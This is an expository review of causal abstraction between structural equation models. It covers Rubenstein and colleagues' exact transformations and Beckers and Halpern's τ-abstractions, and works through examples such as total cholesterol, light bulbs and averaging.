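# Exact transformations between structural equation models and their role in causal abstraction

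## When two causal models describe the same system

Causal abstraction is the study of how causal models of the same system at different levels of detail relate to one another. A causal model predicts what would happen if someone intervened to change the system, as well as what one should expect to observe if no one did. A litre of gas holds about 10²² molecules. A physicist could in principle model the motion of each, but anyone who wants to know how heating affects the pressure will use a model with two or three variables. Both models should predict the same effect of heating. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) gave the first general definition of this agreement, called an exact transformation. It requires that intervening in the detailed, low-level model (L) and then translating the result to the coarse, high-level model (H) gives the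 same result as making the matching intervention in H.

### Total cholesterol

Two causal models of the same system can fail to agree, and Rubenstein and colleagues begin with an example of this. *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, a 2004 paper by Spirtes and Scheines, describes a hypothetical case in which researchers thought total blood cholesterol was an important variable in heart disease. They put patients on diets that raised or lowered the total, and the results conflicted. A higher total came with less heart disease in some experiments and more in others. Spirtes and Scheines explain the conflict by pointing out that the total is the sum of LDL cholesterol, which causes heart disease, and HDL cholesterol, which prevents it.

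Some invented numbers make the trouble plain. Let risk, in arbitrary units, equal LDL − HDL, and take a patient with an LDL of 130 and an HDL of 50. Total cholesterol is 180 and risk is 80. One diet adds 10 to LDL, so the total goes to 190 and risk to 90. Another diet adds 10 to HDL. The total again goes to 190, but risk falls to 70. "Set total cholesterol to 190" therefore has no single effect on risk. (Whether HDL protects anyone is now in doubt, since, as Wang and Zhang (2026) report in *HDL and cardiovascular disease*, drugs that raised it failed to reduce cardiovascular disease and genetic studies found no causal link, although laboratory work still finds protective effects. The example survives either way. If HDL did nothing at all, the second diet would leave risk at 80, which is still not 90.)

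Spirtes and Scheines call a manipulation like this one ambiguous because the value of total cholesterol does not determine the values of the underlying variables. In their version, each kind of cholesterol is either low or high, and the total is medium when exactly one of the two is high. The probability of heart disease is 0.1 if HDL is the high one and 0.8 if LDL is. On their figures, the rate in the whole population is about 0.48, so setting the total to medium might help or harm a patient. Among people who have a medium total without intervention, the rate is about 0.61, which neither manipulation would produce.

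Spirtes and Scheines think the most informative way to describe the effect of a medium total cholesterol level is to give the whole range, 0.1 or 0.8, and they also accept "can't tell". They call a single number misleading, but a randomised trial would produce one. That number would be correct for whatever mixture of LDL and HDL the trial's diet or drug brought about, and nothing in the trial's data would reveal that the result depended on the mixture.

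Adding variables together can be legitimate. Spirtes and Scheines change their figures so that a medium total gives a 0.3 probability of heart disease whatever the mix of LDL and HDL, and setting the total then has a definite effect on heart disease. In the invented numbers, this is the case where risk equals LDL + HDL and both diets raise it by 10. In the slides *Causal Macro Variables*, Eberhardt calls total cholesterol "over-aggregated" in the original case and a legitimate cause in the altered one. Even in the altered case, it is legitimate only for some effects. Spirtes and Scheines's model also contains a disease that HDL alone causes, and the effect of a medium total on that disease still depends on the mix of LDL and HDL.

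### Structural equation models

To state the problem in general one needs a precise object to call a causal model. In this literature the object is a structural equation model, or SEM. It has a list of variables and one equation for each, which gives the variable's value from the other variables and a noise term:

Xᵢ = fᵢ(X, Eᵢ)

The noise variables Eᵢ stand for whatever influences the system from outside the model. They have a probability distribution of their own, and all the randomness in the model comes from them: draw values for the noise, solve the equations, and every variable has a value. An SEM for the cholesterol case could read

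LDL = E₁
HDL = E₂
Risk = LDL − HDL + E₃

In these equations, the variables on the right determine the variable on the left. One can rearrange the third line algebraically into LDL = Risk + HDL − E₃, but the result is false as a causal claim because it implies that a treatment acting on risk alone would change the patient's LDL.

A hard intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with X = x, where x is a constant. Rubenstein and colleagues call this a "perfect intervention". For example, do(LDL = 140) replaces the first line with LDL = 140 and leaves the other two unchanged. This affects Risk, because its equation still contains LDL. Intervening with do(Risk = 0) does not affect LDL or HDL, because neither of their equations contains Risk. An intervention can also set several variables at once by replacing several equations.

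An SEM implies a family of joint distributions over its variables, one for each intervention, including the null intervention of doing nothing, whereas an ordinary statistical model implies only one joint distribution once its parameters have values. To determine whether two causal models agree, we therefore have to compare their families of distributions.

Zennaro's review *Abstraction between Structural Causal Models* (2022) gives the usual definition, which consists of the variables, the noise variables, the equations and the distribution of the noise. Rubenstein and colleagues add an explicit list of the interventions that the model covers. They also let variables influence one another in a loop, provided that under every intervention on the list the equations have exactly one solution for each draw of the noise (strictly, with probability one). Without loops, this condition always holds,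 because one can solve the equations one after another, starting with the variables that depend only on noise.

### Permitted interventions

Why should a causal model come with a list of interventions? Rubenstein and colleagues explain it with a room that has two light bulbs and a window:

B₁ = E₁
B₂ = E₂
Light = OR(B₁, B₂, E₃)

Every variable is 0 or 1, the three noise terms are independent fair coin flips, and OR gives 1 if at least one input is 1. B₁ and B₂ represent the bulbs, and E₃ represents daylight. The room has no curtains and the people in it can't use the switch, but they can remove either or both bulbs. There are therefore four permitted interventions: doing nothing, do(B₁ = 0), do(B₂ = 0), and do(B₁ = 0, B₂ = 0).

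Mathematically, the model allows many more interventions than the four on the list. Each of the three variables can be left alone, set to 0 or set to 1, which makes 27 combinations. But do(B₁ = 1) would require a working switch, and do(Light = 0) would require a way to block the daylight. Rubenstein and colleagues want the interventions in a model to correspond to things that somebody could do physically, or at least hypothetically, and the modeller records those things in the list. Under the four listed interventions, the model's probability of light in the room is 7/8 if nobody touches anything, 3/4 with either one of the bulbs gone, and 1/2 with both gone, when only the daylight is left.

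The list of permitted interventions also determines how much two models have to agree on. Suppose the only permitted interventions for the patient with an HDL of 50 are diets that change LDL and leave HDL where it is. A total cholesterol of t then means an LDL of t − 50 and a risk of t − 100. Setting total cholesterol to 190 now has one effect, a risk of 90, so total cholesterol is a good causal variable. It stops being one if the list includes even one diet that works through HDL, although the biology is the same.

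Interventions also come in an order. Write i ≤ j when j keeps everything that i sets, at the same values, and may set more besides. Then do(B₁ = 0) ≤ do(B₁ = 0, B₂ = 0), because a person can take out the first bulb and afterwards the second without putting anything back. The null intervention comes below all the others. Some pairs have no order: neither of do(B₁ = 0) and do(B₂ = 0) contains the other, and do(LDL = 130) does not come below do(LDL = 140, HDL = 50), since moving from the one to the other means undoing what one has just done. (Mathematicians call an order with such gaps partial.)

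Rubenstein and colleagues count their use of this order among the new ideas of their paper. They want steps that build on each other in L to do so in H as well. If removing the second bulb is a further step at the low level, its high-level description should not require undoing the first step.

### Carrying distributions up a level

A state of a model is a complete set of values for its variables. The state map τ is the function that turns a state of L into a state of H. In the cholesterol case,

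τ(LDL, HDL, Risk) = (LDL + HDL, Risk)

This relationship is arithmetic rather than causal, because LDL and HDL are parts of total cholesterol. In *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014) make the same point about the pixels of an image and its features. They argue that it must be possible, at least to some extent, to manipulate a cause and its effect separately, but nobody can change a feature of an image without changing pixels.

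Since an SEM yields distributions and τ acts on single states, one needs a way of moving a whole distribution from L to H. The push-forward does this. It gives each high-level state the combined probability of all the low-level states that τ sends there. Leaving risk aside, take a population with three kinds of patient, listed by LDL and HDL:

Low level: P(130, 50) = 0.5, P(140, 50) = 0.3, P(130, 60) = 0.2
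High level: P(total = 180) = 0.5, P(total = 190) = 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5

The second line no longer distinguishes between the two kinds of patients at 190. A coarser model is meant to leave out some detail, so this loss is not a problem in itself.

Pushing forward the distribution that L yields under each permitted intervention gives a family of distributions over high-level states. Each distribution is indexed by an intervention on LDL or HDL, not by one on total cholesterol. We still need to determine whether any SEM over the high-level variables yields the same family through its own interventions. With the noise in the risk equation set to zero, do(LDL = 140, HDL = 50) and do(LDL = 130, HDL = 60) both give a total of 190, but the first gives a risk of 90 and the second a risk of 70. A high-level SEM H yields only one distribution under do(Total = 190), so if both low-level interventions map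 to that intervention, H is wrong about at least one of them, whatever its equations are.

### Aggregation before 2017

Researchers had been merging variables for decades by then. In *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, Ando and Simon (1961) studied systems whose variables form groups, with strong links within each group and weak links between them, and represented the long-run behaviour with one variable per group. Iwasaki and Bhandari, in *Formal Basis for Commonsense Abstraction of Dynamic Systems*, repeat Simon's illustration of a building where heat evens out quickly among the offices of one room and slowly between rooms, so one temperature per room is enough. In 1994, Iwasaki and Simon applied the approach to causal modelling with what they called dynamic causal models. Weinberger (2020) explains in *Near-Decomposability and the Time-Scale Relativity of Causal Representations*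 that these models represent the causal relations in a system that has not yet reached equilibrium.

Chalupka and colleagues came closest to the cholesterol problem. They construct the high-level variable instead of taking it as given. They merge two low-level states if setting the system to either one has the same effect, and keep them separate otherwise. The simulation in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* by Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2015) includes a case similar to total cholesterol. An image with a horizontal bar makes a group of simulated neurons fire a joint pulse with probability 0.8, while a vertical bar has no effect on the pulse. "Show a vertical bar" is therefore an ambiguous manipulation, because the probability of a pulse is 0 or 0.8 depending on whether the image also has a horizontal bar.

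Their construction handles one cause and one effect, both discrete. Scientists more often start with two existing models, each with many variables and its own equations, and some idea of how the states of one translate into states of the other. The earlier work had no general test for whether two such models agree about the interventions people can make.

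## Rubenstein et al.: agreement under the permitted interventions

Rubenstein and colleagues supply such a test. It takes two SEMs, L and H, each with its own list of permitted interventions, and a state map τ. H is an exact τ-transformation of L if there is an intervention map ω, from L's list to H's, that is surjective and order-preserving and satisfies

τ(P_L^do(i)) = P_H^do(ω(i)) for every permitted low-level intervention i

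P_L^do(i) is the distribution that L yields under intervention i, and applying τ to it means taking the push-forward. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, interpret the equation to mean that two procedures must give the same distribution for every intervention on L's list. One is to intervene in L and map the resulting distribution to H with τ. The other is to map the intervention to H with ω and solve H's equations under it.

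Surjective means that every intervention on H's list corresponds to at least one on L's. So if every intervention in L corresponds to something a person could physically do, so does every intervention in H. Without this condition, a modeller could add an intervention to H that nobody can carry out and let H predict anything about it.

Order-preserving means that i ≤ j implies ω(i) ≤ ω(j), so interventions that build on each other in L also do so in H. Rubenstein and colleagues deliberately leave out the converse, which would force ω to match interventions one to one. H could then never have fewer permitted interventions than L.

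The definition is loose in other ways. It requires only that some suitable ω exist, whereas *Causal Abstraction* (2023) tests a particular pair of τ and ω. It also allows H to have states outside the image of τ, as *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) points out. Beckers and Halpern later objected to both allowances.

Even so, for many choices of τ no H exists. Every hard intervention except the null one makes at least one variable constant. If a low-level intervention leaves all the high-level variables random, only the null intervention in H could match it. This gives a quick way to show that a transformation is not exact.

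### Chains of models, chains of interventions

Renaming the variables of a model is an exact transformation, which Rubenstein and colleagues call "a good sanity check". Exact transformations also compose (their Lemma 5). If M is an exact transformation of L, and H is an exact transformation of M, then H is an exact transformation of L. The proof applies the two state maps one after the other, and likewise the two intervention maps. The combined intervention map ω is still surjective and order-preserving. One can therefore simplify a large model in small steps and check each step separately.

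Their Theorem 6 concerns chains of interventions. Take two permitted interventions with i ≤ j, so that someone could do i first and then go on to j. The theorem states that this diagram commutes, meaning that every path from one corner to another gives the same result:

```
P_L  --do(i)-->     P_L^do(i)     --do(j)-->     P_L^do(j)
 |                      |                            |
 τ                      τ                            τ
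 v                      v                            v
P_H  --do(ω(i))-->  P_H^do(ω(i))  --do(ω(j))-->  P_H^do(ω(j))
```

The left-hand square follows from the definition. The right-hand square also requires ω to preserve order, because the arrow from P_H^do(ω(i)) to P_H^do(ω(j)) exists only if ω(j) adds to ω(i) without undoing any of it.

Rubenstein and colleagues conclude from the theorem that if H is an exact transformation of L, anyone who cares only about the high-level variables can reason with H and ignore L. They infer that the high-level variables are then causal entities in their own right, not merely functions of the real causes. They add that statements such as "raising temperature increases pressure" are meaningful only in this case. Whether the high-level variables have this status depends on the list of permitted interventions, as it does for total cholesterol.

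### Why the order matters

Two examples in the paper show what happens when the equation and surjectivity hold but order preservation fails. Both use a low-level model with three variables, where X₃ = X₁ + X₂ + E₃. The permitted interventions are doing nothing, do(X₂ = 0), and do(X₁ = 0, X₂ = 0). The state map sets Y₁ = X₁ + X₂ and Y₂ = X₃.

In Example 7, X₁ = E₁ and X₂ = −E₁, so the two cancel when there is no intervention. The high-level model is Y₁ = F₁ and Y₂ = Y₁ + F₂, where F₁ is distributed as E₁ and F₂ as E₃. Its permitted interventions are doing nothing and do(Y₁ = 0). For example, suppose E₁ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of E₃.

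| Low-level intervention | Resulting Y₁ | Match in H |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | always 0 | do(Y₁ = 0) |
| do(X₂ = 0) | +1 or −1 | nothing |
| do(X₁ = 0, X₂ = 0) | always 0 | do(Y₁ = 0) |

The distributions agree in every row, and both of H's interventions appear in the last column. But the table matches doing nothing in L with do(Y₁ = 0) in H, and do(X₂ = 0) in L with doing nothing in H. Order preservation rules this out, because doing nothing comes below do(X₂ = 0) in L, while do(Y₁ = 0) does not come below doing nothing in H.

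No other H would do better. The map between interventions is surjective, so some low-level intervention maps to doing nothing in H. Doing nothing in L comes below that intervention, and the map preserves order, so doing nothing in L must also map to doing nothing in H. H must therefore yield Y₁ = 0 without intervention. But do(X₂ = 0) leaves both Y₁ and Y₂ random, so it too could match only doing nothing in H, where Y₁ is not random.

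Example 8 shows that order preservation cannot be replaced by the weaker requirement that ω send doing nothing to doing nothing. In L, X₁ is always 1 and X₂ is random noise. H has Y₁ = 1 + F₁, with F₁ distributed like X₂. Setting X₂ to 0 makes the sum X₁ + X₂ equal 1, so it maps to do(Y₁ = 1). Setting both to 0 makes the sum 0, so it maps to do(Y₁ = 0). All the distributions agree again, and doing nothing maps to doing nothing. But if X₂ has already been set to 0, setting X₁ to 0 as well only adds an intervention in L, while in H it means replacing do(Y₁ = 1) with do(Y₁ = 0). Weichwald (2019), in *Pragmatism and Variable Transformations in Causal Modelling*, draws the diagram of Theorem 6 for this case with the last arrow in the bottom row missing.

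Every individual prediction in Example 8 is correct, and H gives the right distribution for what happens when the sum is 0. But the account of how interventions build on one another fails, which matters more to someone who intervenes in stages than to someone who intervenes only once. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* defines exact transformations without requiring order preservation.

### Dropping variables

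The paper then proves that three common ways of simplifying a model are exact, given suitable lists of interventions. The simplest is to leave variables out, and Theorem 9 covers variables that affect nothing else in the model. In the room with two bulbs, Light does not appear on the right-hand side of any equation, so one can delete it and keep a model of the bulbs. This works even if the list includes do(Light = 0), which represents hanging curtains. The intervention map ω removes any setting of Light, so do(B₁ = 0, Light = 0) and do(B₁ = 0) both become do(B₁ = 0). Here ω is not one to one, which is why the definition of an exact transformation could not require the converse of order preservation.

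Theorem 10 covers variables that do affect others, provided that no permitted intervention touches them and the model has no loops. Consider a common cause A of two variables:

A = E₁
B = A + E₂
C = A + E₃

Substituting the first equation into the other two eliminates A and gives B = E₁ + E₂ and C = E₁ + E₃. The noise terms of B and C both contain E₁, so they are correlated. Most definitions of an SEM require independent noise terms. Rubenstein and colleagues drop this requirement, and the theorem would be false with it.

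Adding do(A = 5) to the permitted interventions makes the transformation inexact. B and C both remain random under do(A = 5), so it could match only the case with no intervention, but B and C have a different distribution in that case.

Together, the two theorems explain why researchers can study only part of a system. Researchers can ignore downstream effects, skip the intermediate steps of a mechanism, and treat upstream causes as noise, as long as they do not plan to intervene on the steps and causes they leave out.

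### Averaging

Theorem 11 replaces many variables with their averages. L has n variables W₁, …, Wₙ that consist only of noise, and m variables Z₁, …, Zₘ, each a weighted sum of the W's plus noise. The weights form a matrix A with one row for each Z and one column for each W. The theorem requires every column to have the same sum, a, so each W has the same total influence on the Z's, though its influence on individual Z's may vary. H has two variables, the mean of the W's and the mean of the Z's.

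Take two of each and leave out the noise in the Z's:

Z₁ = W₁ + 2W₂
Z₂ = W₁

The columns for W₁ and W₂ sum to 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 0 = 2, so a = 2. Setting W to (1, 3) makes Z equal to (7, 1), so the mean of W is 2 and the mean of Z is 4. Setting W to (3, 1) makes Z equal to (5, 3), and the means are again 2 and 4. The mean of W determines the mean of Z, so do(mean W = 2) has only one effect on the mean of Z.

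The paper gives the wrong coefficient for this effect. Its high-level equation is mean Z = (a/m) · mean W plus noise, which in the example gives (2/2) · 2 = 2 when the right answer is 4. The sum of the Z's is a times the sum of the W's, and the sum of the W's is n times their mean. The coefficient should therefore be an/m, which gives (2 · 2/2) · 2 = 4. Beckers and Halpern write an/m when they restate the example, without mentioning the change, while Weichwald and Rubenstein (2020), in *Advances in Latent Variable and Causal Models*, still print a/m in their doctoral theses. Only the coefficient is wrong, and the theorem holds with an/m in its place.

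If we change the second equation to Z₂ = W₁ + W₂, the columns sum to 2 and 3. Setting W to (1, 3) then gives Z = (7, 4), whose mean is 5.5, while setting W to (3, 1) gives Z = (5, 4), whose mean is 4.5. The mean of W is 2 in both cases, so do(mean W = 2) would need two different effects, as in the total cholesterol example.

Equal column sums are not enough. The theorem also restricts the permitted interventions to those that set all the W's, all the Z's, or both. Intervening on W₁ alone can produce a distribution that no intervention in H matches. This happens in the original equations if W₁ and W₂ are independent coin flips worth 0 or 1. With no intervention, the mean of W is 0, ½ or 1, with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼. Under do(W₁ = 1), it is ½ or 1, with equal probability. The mean of Z is twice the mean of W, so it varies too. Every intervention in H except doing nothing fixes at least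 one of these means, and doing nothing gives a different distribution.

This limits one of the uses that Rubenstein and colleagues suggest, modeling the brain through the average activity of its regions. The permitted interventions could include an experiment that fixes the activity of every neuron in a region, but not one that fixes a single neuron and leaves the rest to vary.

A theorem is needed to get H because adding the averages to L as extra variables and then deleting everything else does not give the right causal structure. As Rubenstein explains in his thesis, this leaves mean W and mean Z with correlated noise and no causal arrow between them. The purpose is to find the structure among the high-level variables, in this case that one average affects the other.

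### Systems that settle down

In Theorem 12, L describes a system that changes in steps. Each variable's next value is a weighted sum of the current values plus noise, which is drawn once and stays the same at every step. The theorem assumes that each step shrinks the distance between any two states by at least a fixed factor, which guarantees that the system settles. A permitted intervention holds one or more variables at fixed values for all time, and τ maps the whole history to the state in which the system settles.

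Let the next values, marked with a prime, be

X₁′ = 0.5·X₂ + 1
X₂′ = 0.5·X₁ + 1

From (0, 0) the system goes to (1, 1), then (1.5, 1.5), then (1.75, 1.75), and it settles at (2, 2). If someone holds X₁ at 0 throughout, X₂ settles at 1. The high-level model has one variable for each resting value:

Y₁ = 0.5·Y₂ + 1
Y₂ = 0.5·Y₁ + 1

The only solution is (2, 2). Under do(Y₁ = 0) the first equation disappears and the second gives Y₂ = 1, so H agrees with L in both cases. (If a variable also depends on its own previous value with weight Aᵢᵢ, one divides the rest of its equation by 1 − Aᵢᵢ.)

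H is cyclic, since Y₁ and Y₂ depend on each other. It is derived from L, which is acyclic because it has a separate variable for each quantity at each moment, and each variable depends only on those from the moment before. People usually read structural equations as steps that happen one after another, but a loop has no first step. The loop in H still has a clear meaning, because it describes where the process in L ends up rather than the order in which things happen.

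The set of permitted interventions again has to be chosen carefully. An intervention that held X₁ at 0 only on even-numbered steps would make X₁ alternate between 0 and 2 forever, so τ would have no resting state to return.

The fixed noise is also essential. Weichwald proves that if the noise is drawn anew at every step, an exact transformation into a linear model with Gaussian noise is in general impossible. For example, let A′ = E and B′ = 0.5·A + F, with E and F drawn anew each time from a normal distribution with variance 1. At any moment A and B are uncorrelated, because B depends on the *previous* value of A, and B has a variance of 1.25. If someone holds A at a, B has a mean of 0.5a and a variance of 1. To match that, H needs Y₂ = 0.5·Y₁ + noise of variance 1. Without an intervention, Y₁ and Y₂ must be uncorrelated, so the noise in Y₂ has to offset the influence of Y₁. This gives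 Y₂ a variance of 0.75 instead of the required 1.25, so no choice of noise makes H match both with and without the intervention.

### What the authors left undone

Rubenstein and colleagues leave approximation to future work. Exactness requires identical distributions, and they accept that a small model with slight errors may be better than an accurate but complicated one. This is difficult to reconcile with their claim that high-level causal statements are meaningful only under an exact transformation, since hardly any model in use would meet that requirement.

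As a first step, Weichwald's thesis defines H as an ε-approximate transformation if, for every permitted intervention, the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how poorly one distribution approximates another) is at most ε. For the process with A and B, using the equations Y₁ = F₁ and Y₂ = 0.5·Y₁ + F₂ with independent noise gives an ε of about 0.14. This H is correct whenever someone holds A or B fixed. It is wrong only about the undisturbed system, where it predicts a correlation of about 0.45 that does not exist.

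Weichwald's ε bounds the worst-case error. *Causal Optimal Transport of Abstractions* (2023) instead averages the error over the interventions, with weights chosen by the modeller, so a model can score well and still be badly wrong about a rare intervention. *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (2023) counts the error as infinite, and so beyond any tolerance, if A causes B in L while the counterpart of B causes the counterpart of A in H.

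The paper also leaves out counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened in a particular case had someone acted differently. Exact transformations compare distributions, which do not determine counterfactuals. Suppose a coin flip decides whether a patient takes a drug, and a second, hidden flip decides recovery. In one model, the patient recovers if the hidden flip is heads, with or without the drug. In another, the patient recovers on heads without the drug and on tails with it. Both models give a recovery rate of one half under every intervention on the drug, and each is an exact transformation of the other. But for a patient who did not take the drug and did not recover, the first model implies that the drug would have made no difference, while the second implies that it would have worked.

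Finally, there is no criterion for choosing among the exact transformations of a model. Every model L has at least the transformation that leaves it unchanged and the one that maps all its states to a single variable that is always 0, with doing nothing as the only permitted intervention in H. Neither is useful, and the definition does not rank the models in between. Rubenstein and colleagues conjecture that their framework could help extend the method of Chalupka and colleagues from discrete to continuous variables. Rubenstein's thesis, three years later, still lists the criterion as missing. *Towards Computing an Optimal Abstraction for Structural Causal Models* (2022) approaches the problem by measuring the error of candidate abstractions, using a distance for which the error of a chain of abstractions is at most the sum of the errors of its links. However, error alone cannot determine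 the choice, because both of the useless transformations have zero error.

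## Beckers and Halpern: the state map should fix the interventions

The definition of an exact transformation lets whoever compares two models choose the intervention map ω. Beckers and Halpern argue that this freedom, along with a free choice of probabilities, allows exact transformations between unrelated models. In their view, H is an abstraction of L only if the differences between them are inessential. They tighten the definition step by step until the state map τ alone determines which interventions match.

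### What an exact transformation can hide

A model can be an exact transformation of an unrelated one. For example, one model might describe a patient's cholesterol and another a room with two light bulbs. Suppose the noise in each is fixed, so that each has a single possible outcome, and the only permitted intervention is doing nothing. If τ sends every state of the cholesterol model to the room model's one outcome, both sides of the defining equation put probability 1 on that outcome, so the room model is an exact transformation of the cholesterol model. The same construction works in the other direction.

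Beckers and Halpern blame the probabilities. When only one noise setting can occur, H's equations can be anything at all for the other settings. They therefore define a uniform transformation, in which τ and ω stay fixed and every noise distribution in L must have some noise distribution in H that makes the transformation exact. They prove that this amounts to having a function τ_U, from noise settings of L to noise settings of H, with

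τ(L(u, i)) = H(τ_U(u), ω(i)) for every noise setting u and permitted intervention i

Here L(u, i) is the state that L reaches with noise u under intervention i. The models now have to agree for each noise setting, not only in their distributions. This requirement distinguishes the two drug models of the previous section. One has patients who recover with or without the drug. The other has no noise setting that produces such a patient, so τ_U cannot map that case to a matching one.

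Uniformity does not rule out the pair of unrelated models, although Beckers and Halpern say it does. The pair's τ is constant, so τ_U can send every noise setting of L to the one that gives the right outcome in H. Their later requirement that τ be surjective, meaning that every state of H comes from some state of L, does rule the pair out.

They add it because of a case where the "high" level has more detail than the low one. H can be built from any L by adding a variable X* that influences all the others. H works exactly like L when X* = 1, but its equations can do anything when X* = 0. The map τ copies the state of L and appends X* = 1. If H's noise always makes X* equal 1, then H is a uniform transformation of L, even though half of H's states correspond to nothing in L.

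Their other objection concerns ω. Let X₁ be a switch and X₂ a lamp, each 0 or 1:

Model A: X₁ = U₁, X₂ = X₁
Model B: X₁ = U₁, X₂ = U₂

The switch controls the lamp in A and does nothing in B. The permitted interventions set the switch in A, and set both the switch and the lamp to the same value in B. Let τ leave every state as it is, and let ω match do(X₁ = 1) in A with do(X₁ = 1, X₂ = 1) in B, and likewise for 0. Each model is then a uniform transformation of the other.

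Rubenstein and colleagues assume that doing nothing is always permitted, but neither list includes it. Adding it doesn't fix their definition, because they allow correlated noise. If U₁ and U₂ are always equal, the lamp in B matches the switch even when nobody intervenes, and the two models are still exact transformations of each other.

Rubenstein and colleagues could reply that consistency was always relative to the permitted interventions. Beckers and Halpern partly concede this, writing that for those interventions "there is in fact no problem". Someone limited to them will never observe a false prediction from either model.

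The reply is a weaker defence of the conclusion Rubenstein and colleagues draw from exactness, that the high-level variables are causal entities in their own right. The switch is a cause of the lamp's state in A but not in B, and we can't tell from agreement under these lists which is right.

### Computing ω from τ

Beckers and Halpern's remedy is a rule that computes the intervention map from the state map. To find the match for a low-level intervention do(X = x):

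1. Collect every low-level state in which X = x, including states that the equations would never produce.
2. Apply τ to each of them.
3. If the result is exactly the set of high-level states in which Y = y, for some high-level variables Y, the match is do(Y = y). If the result is all high-level states, the match is doing nothing. Otherwise there is no match.

In the cholesterol case, do(LDL = 140, HDL = 50) does not fix risk, so step 2 gives every high-level state with a total of 190, and the match is do(Total = 190). Setting only LDL to 140 allows any total of 140 or more. No high-level intervention gives exactly that set of states, so do(LDL = 140) has no match.

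H is a τ-abstraction of L if τ is surjective, a surjective τ_U satisfies the equation above with this computed ω, and H's permitted interventions are exactly the matches of L's. The rule guarantees that ω preserves order, so the definition doesn't need to require it. The switch and lamp example no longer qualifies. τ is the identity there, so ω must be too, and do(X₁ = 1) in A would have to match do(X₁ = 1) in B, which B does not permit.

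A τ-abstraction still depends on the lists of permitted interventions. Suppose the switch controls the lamp in one model, the lamp controls the switch in the other, and the only permitted intervention is doing nothing. The switch and lamp always agree in both models, so each model is a τ-abstraction of the other. With a strong abstraction, the modeller no longer chooses the lists. L's list must contain every intervention for which the rule finds a match, and these matches must include every possible intervention on H. The lists must now include setting the switch, which changes the lamp in only one of the models.

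Constructive abstraction, the strictest notion, is a strong abstraction in which each high-level variable is computed from its own separate group of low-level variables, with one further group for variables that H leaves out. Beckers and Halpern illustrate the idea with a campaign that uses two advertisements to try to persuade 99 voters. H replaces the voters with three groups of 33 and records only the number of yes votes in each group and who won. Setting all 33 votes in a group corresponds to setting that group's total in H, but setting one person's vote has no corresponding intervention.

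Beckers and Halpern keep the weaker notions because some sensible abstractions are not strong. Let L describe an object's velocity V, height H₀ and mass M, which don't affect one another, and let the high-level variables be its kinetic energy ½MV² and potential energy 9.81MH₀. An object of any given positive mass can have any combination of energies, so the rule matches do(M = 2) with doing nothing. But if all three quantities would otherwise equal 1, doubling the mass raises the energies from 0.5 and 9.81 to 1 and 19.62, so the same high-level prediction can't be right both for do(M = 2) and for doing nothing. The high-level model is still useful, and is a τ-abstraction, if the only low-level interventions allowed are doing nothing and setting all three variables at once.

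In another of Beckers and Halpern's examples, the high-level variables count the black pixels in the upper half and in the left half of a 100 × 100 grid. The halves share 2,500 pixels, so the counts can't differ by more than 2,500, and setting either count restricts the other. They call this a τ-abstraction that is not strong. On a strict reading, it isn't a τ-abstraction either, because τ must be surjective and no grid gives counts of 5,000 and 0.

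### The dropped mediator

Beckers and Halpern state that all three of Rubenstein and colleagues' kinds of example are constructive abstractions. The simplest test is a chain in which X affects Y only through Z:

X = U
Z = X
Y = Z

Rubenstein and colleagues allow a modeller to drop Z as long as no permitted intervention touches it. If the state map fixes the interventions, do(Z = 0) corresponds to the null intervention, because X and Y can still take any values. When U = 1, X and Y are both 1 without intervention, but under do(Z = 0), X is 1 and Y is 0. H would have to give both results for the same noise setting and the same null intervention, which no equations can do.

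The modeller can't leave do(Z = 0) off the list either, because a strong abstraction includes every intervention that has a match. So dropping a mediator is not a constructive abstraction by Beckers and Halpern's own definition, by the same reasoning they use against the energy model. Dropping a variable that affects nothing else does meet the definition. For example, do(Light = 0) also matches doing nothing, and it doesn't affect the bulbs.

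The averaging theorem has a similar problem. Its variables range over all real numbers, so after do(W₁ = 5) the mean of W₁ and W₂ could still be anything, and the rule again matches the intervention with doing nothing. But if the two would otherwise have been 1 and 3, the intervention moves their mean from 2 to 4. Beckers and Halpern say that only the interventions on the theorem's list have matches. That would be true if every variable had a bounded range, and the example would then pass. For systems that settle down, the problem is that τ must map every low-level state to a high-level one, and a history that never settles has no resting state to map to.

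These failures are easy to repair by letting the modeller choose the low-level list again and requiring only that its matches include every high-level intervention. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) restates strong abstraction this way, and *Aligning Graphical and Functional Causal Abstractions* (2024) does the same for constructive abstraction. The chain then passes with a list that contains only interventions on X and Y. However, the modeller's choice matters again, which strong abstraction was meant to prevent.

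Massidda, Geiger and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Abstraction with Soft Interventions*, also leave the lists free, but they end up stricter about mediators. A soft intervention replaces an equation with another equation, not necessarily a constant, so some interventions on L that had no match in H now have one. Suppose L adds two bits, Y₁ and Y₂, and stores the result as two output bits, while H stores the sum as one number, Y₃. Fixing the last output bit at 1 makes the sum 1 or 3, depending on the inputs. This matches the soft intervention Y₃ = 2Y₁Y₂ + 1 on H, but no hard intervention, which would set Y₃ to a constant.

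To make the matches unique, Massidda and colleagues require the equations of L and H to agree at every state, even states that never occur. In the chain, the state X = 1, Z = 0 never occurs without intervention, but L's equation for Y gives 0 there and H's gives 1. Their definition therefore rules out dropping a mediator, whichever interventions are on the list. The chain is a counterexample to their claim that the definition coincides with τ-abstraction when all interventions are hard. The stricter definition also doesn't guarantee correct predictions about the world. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) adapts the adder example to show that a constructive soft abstraction can turn a valid model into an invalid one, under one way of deciding which real actions count as which interventions.

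### Are strong abstractions constructive?

Beckers and Halpern conjectured that every strong abstraction is also constructive, perhaps under a few minor technical conditions. Wentworth doubted this in the online review *Definitions of Causal Abstraction* and proposed a fluid as a counterexample. The same fluid can be described by its particles or by the density at each point. He later withdrew the example because it is not a τ-abstraction. He then offered another, in which L scrambles some variables and τ unscrambles them.

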